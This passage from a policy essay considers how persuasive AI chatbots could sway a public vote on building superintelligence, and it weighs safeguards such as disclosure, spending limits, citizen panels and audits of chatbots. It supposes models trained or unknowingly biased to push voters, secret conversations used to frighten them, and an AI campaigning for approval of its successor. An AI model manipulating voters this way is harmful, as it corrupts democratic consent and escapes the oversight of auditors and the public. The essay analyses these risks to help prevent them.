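If 45% of the public supported superintelligence, the most persuasive model could produce a majority by talking to half the voters the day before the vote. If the vote came a month after those conversations, the effect would be too small. Both estimates assume that people would agree to talk to the model, but participants in these experiments were paid to do so. Zhongren Chen, Kalla and colleagues took this problem into account in 2025 and estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost $48 to $74, somewhat less than the roughly $100 it costs by conventional campaigning.

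### A vote shaped by the technology in question

Public support would be easier to manufacture if voters already used the chatbot for other things. Suppose a company seeks permission to build a superintelligence, and millions of people ask its current model whether to vote yes. The company could train the model to favour yes. Even if it didn't, the model might lean that way because of something in its training that nobody noticed. If developers could reliably rule out such unnoticed leanings, there would be less reason for a ban.

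Opponents can't see and reply to millions of different private conversations the way they can with a television advertisement. A developer could also use this secrecy to frighten voters into blocking a competitor.

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that people's acceptance of a power doesn't help to justify it if that power produced the acceptance. A king who controls every school, for example, can't cite his subjects' loyalty as proof that he deserves to rule. The principle also applies to a company whose AI has talked the public into letting the company build a stronger one. Taken strictly, though, the principle would also discount the vote of someone who had only asked a chatbot to explain the proposal and received an accurate answer, and voters might need that help to judge such a technical project.

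The Statement calls for approval before superintelligence exists, so a superintelligence could not campaign for its own creation. But the AI system immediately before it could campaign for that approval, and might be the most persuasive system built by then.

### Rules for a fair vote

Disclosure laws could reveal hidden sponsors, but they would have to require the original donor's name, because voters can't tell who is behind a new Delaware company from its name. They would also have to cover influencers and nonprofits. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) recommends stronger transparency rules of this kind. Disclosure would do less to limit persuasion by chatbots. In 2025, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans persuasive messages about policy, and telling them that AI had written the messages didn't make the messages less effective.

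Spending limits would prevent one side from drowning out the other. Britain limited each lead campaign in its 2016 referendum on the European Union to £7 million and gave each one public money. Two years after the vote, the Electoral Commission fined the winning side £61,000 for exceeding the limit by almost £500,000, but the result stood. In a vote on superintelligence, regulators would need to audit spending before the result took effect. In the United States, the courts would probably strike down a limit, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that companies may spend money on referendums. The Campaign Legal Center wants to overturn the legal framework that allows unlimited spending, but that would take far longer than passing a new disclosure law.

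A government can give voters independent information without restricting anybody's speech. In 2010 Oregon began asking about two dozen voters, chosen by lot, to study a ballot measure for several days and write a page of findings for the official voters' pamphlet. A panel on superintelligence could do the same after questioning both sides. Voters could then compare its findings with claims from advertisements and chatbots, though people who never open the pamphlet would be no better informed.

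A delay between two votes lets the effect of a burst of persuasion fade, but not if the campaign continues throughout. Banning campaigns from using AI in the last month before each vote would help more. Campaigners could still use people, posters and debates to answer late accusations.

Restrictions on AI campaigning could also apply to chatbots. A law could forbid developers from training or instructing chatbots to favour either side, and require the chatbots to give accurate evidence for both. Independent auditors could ask each model, including the version that ordinary customers use, thousands of questions and publish the answers. Costello's results suggest that a rule about accuracy would help, although true but selective answers can still mislead people.

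The biggest gap in auditing would be models that people can download and run themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small, freely available model to be about as persuasive as GPT-4o, so a campaign wouldn't need a leading company's help, and auditors might never find out about it.

Legislators could account for undetected influence by requiring a larger majority. If the most persuasive model in the experiments reached half the voters just before the vote, it would raise support from 50% to 58%, which is still short of a 60% threshold. But that estimate comes from models available in 2025, and a more persuasive successor could push support past 60%.
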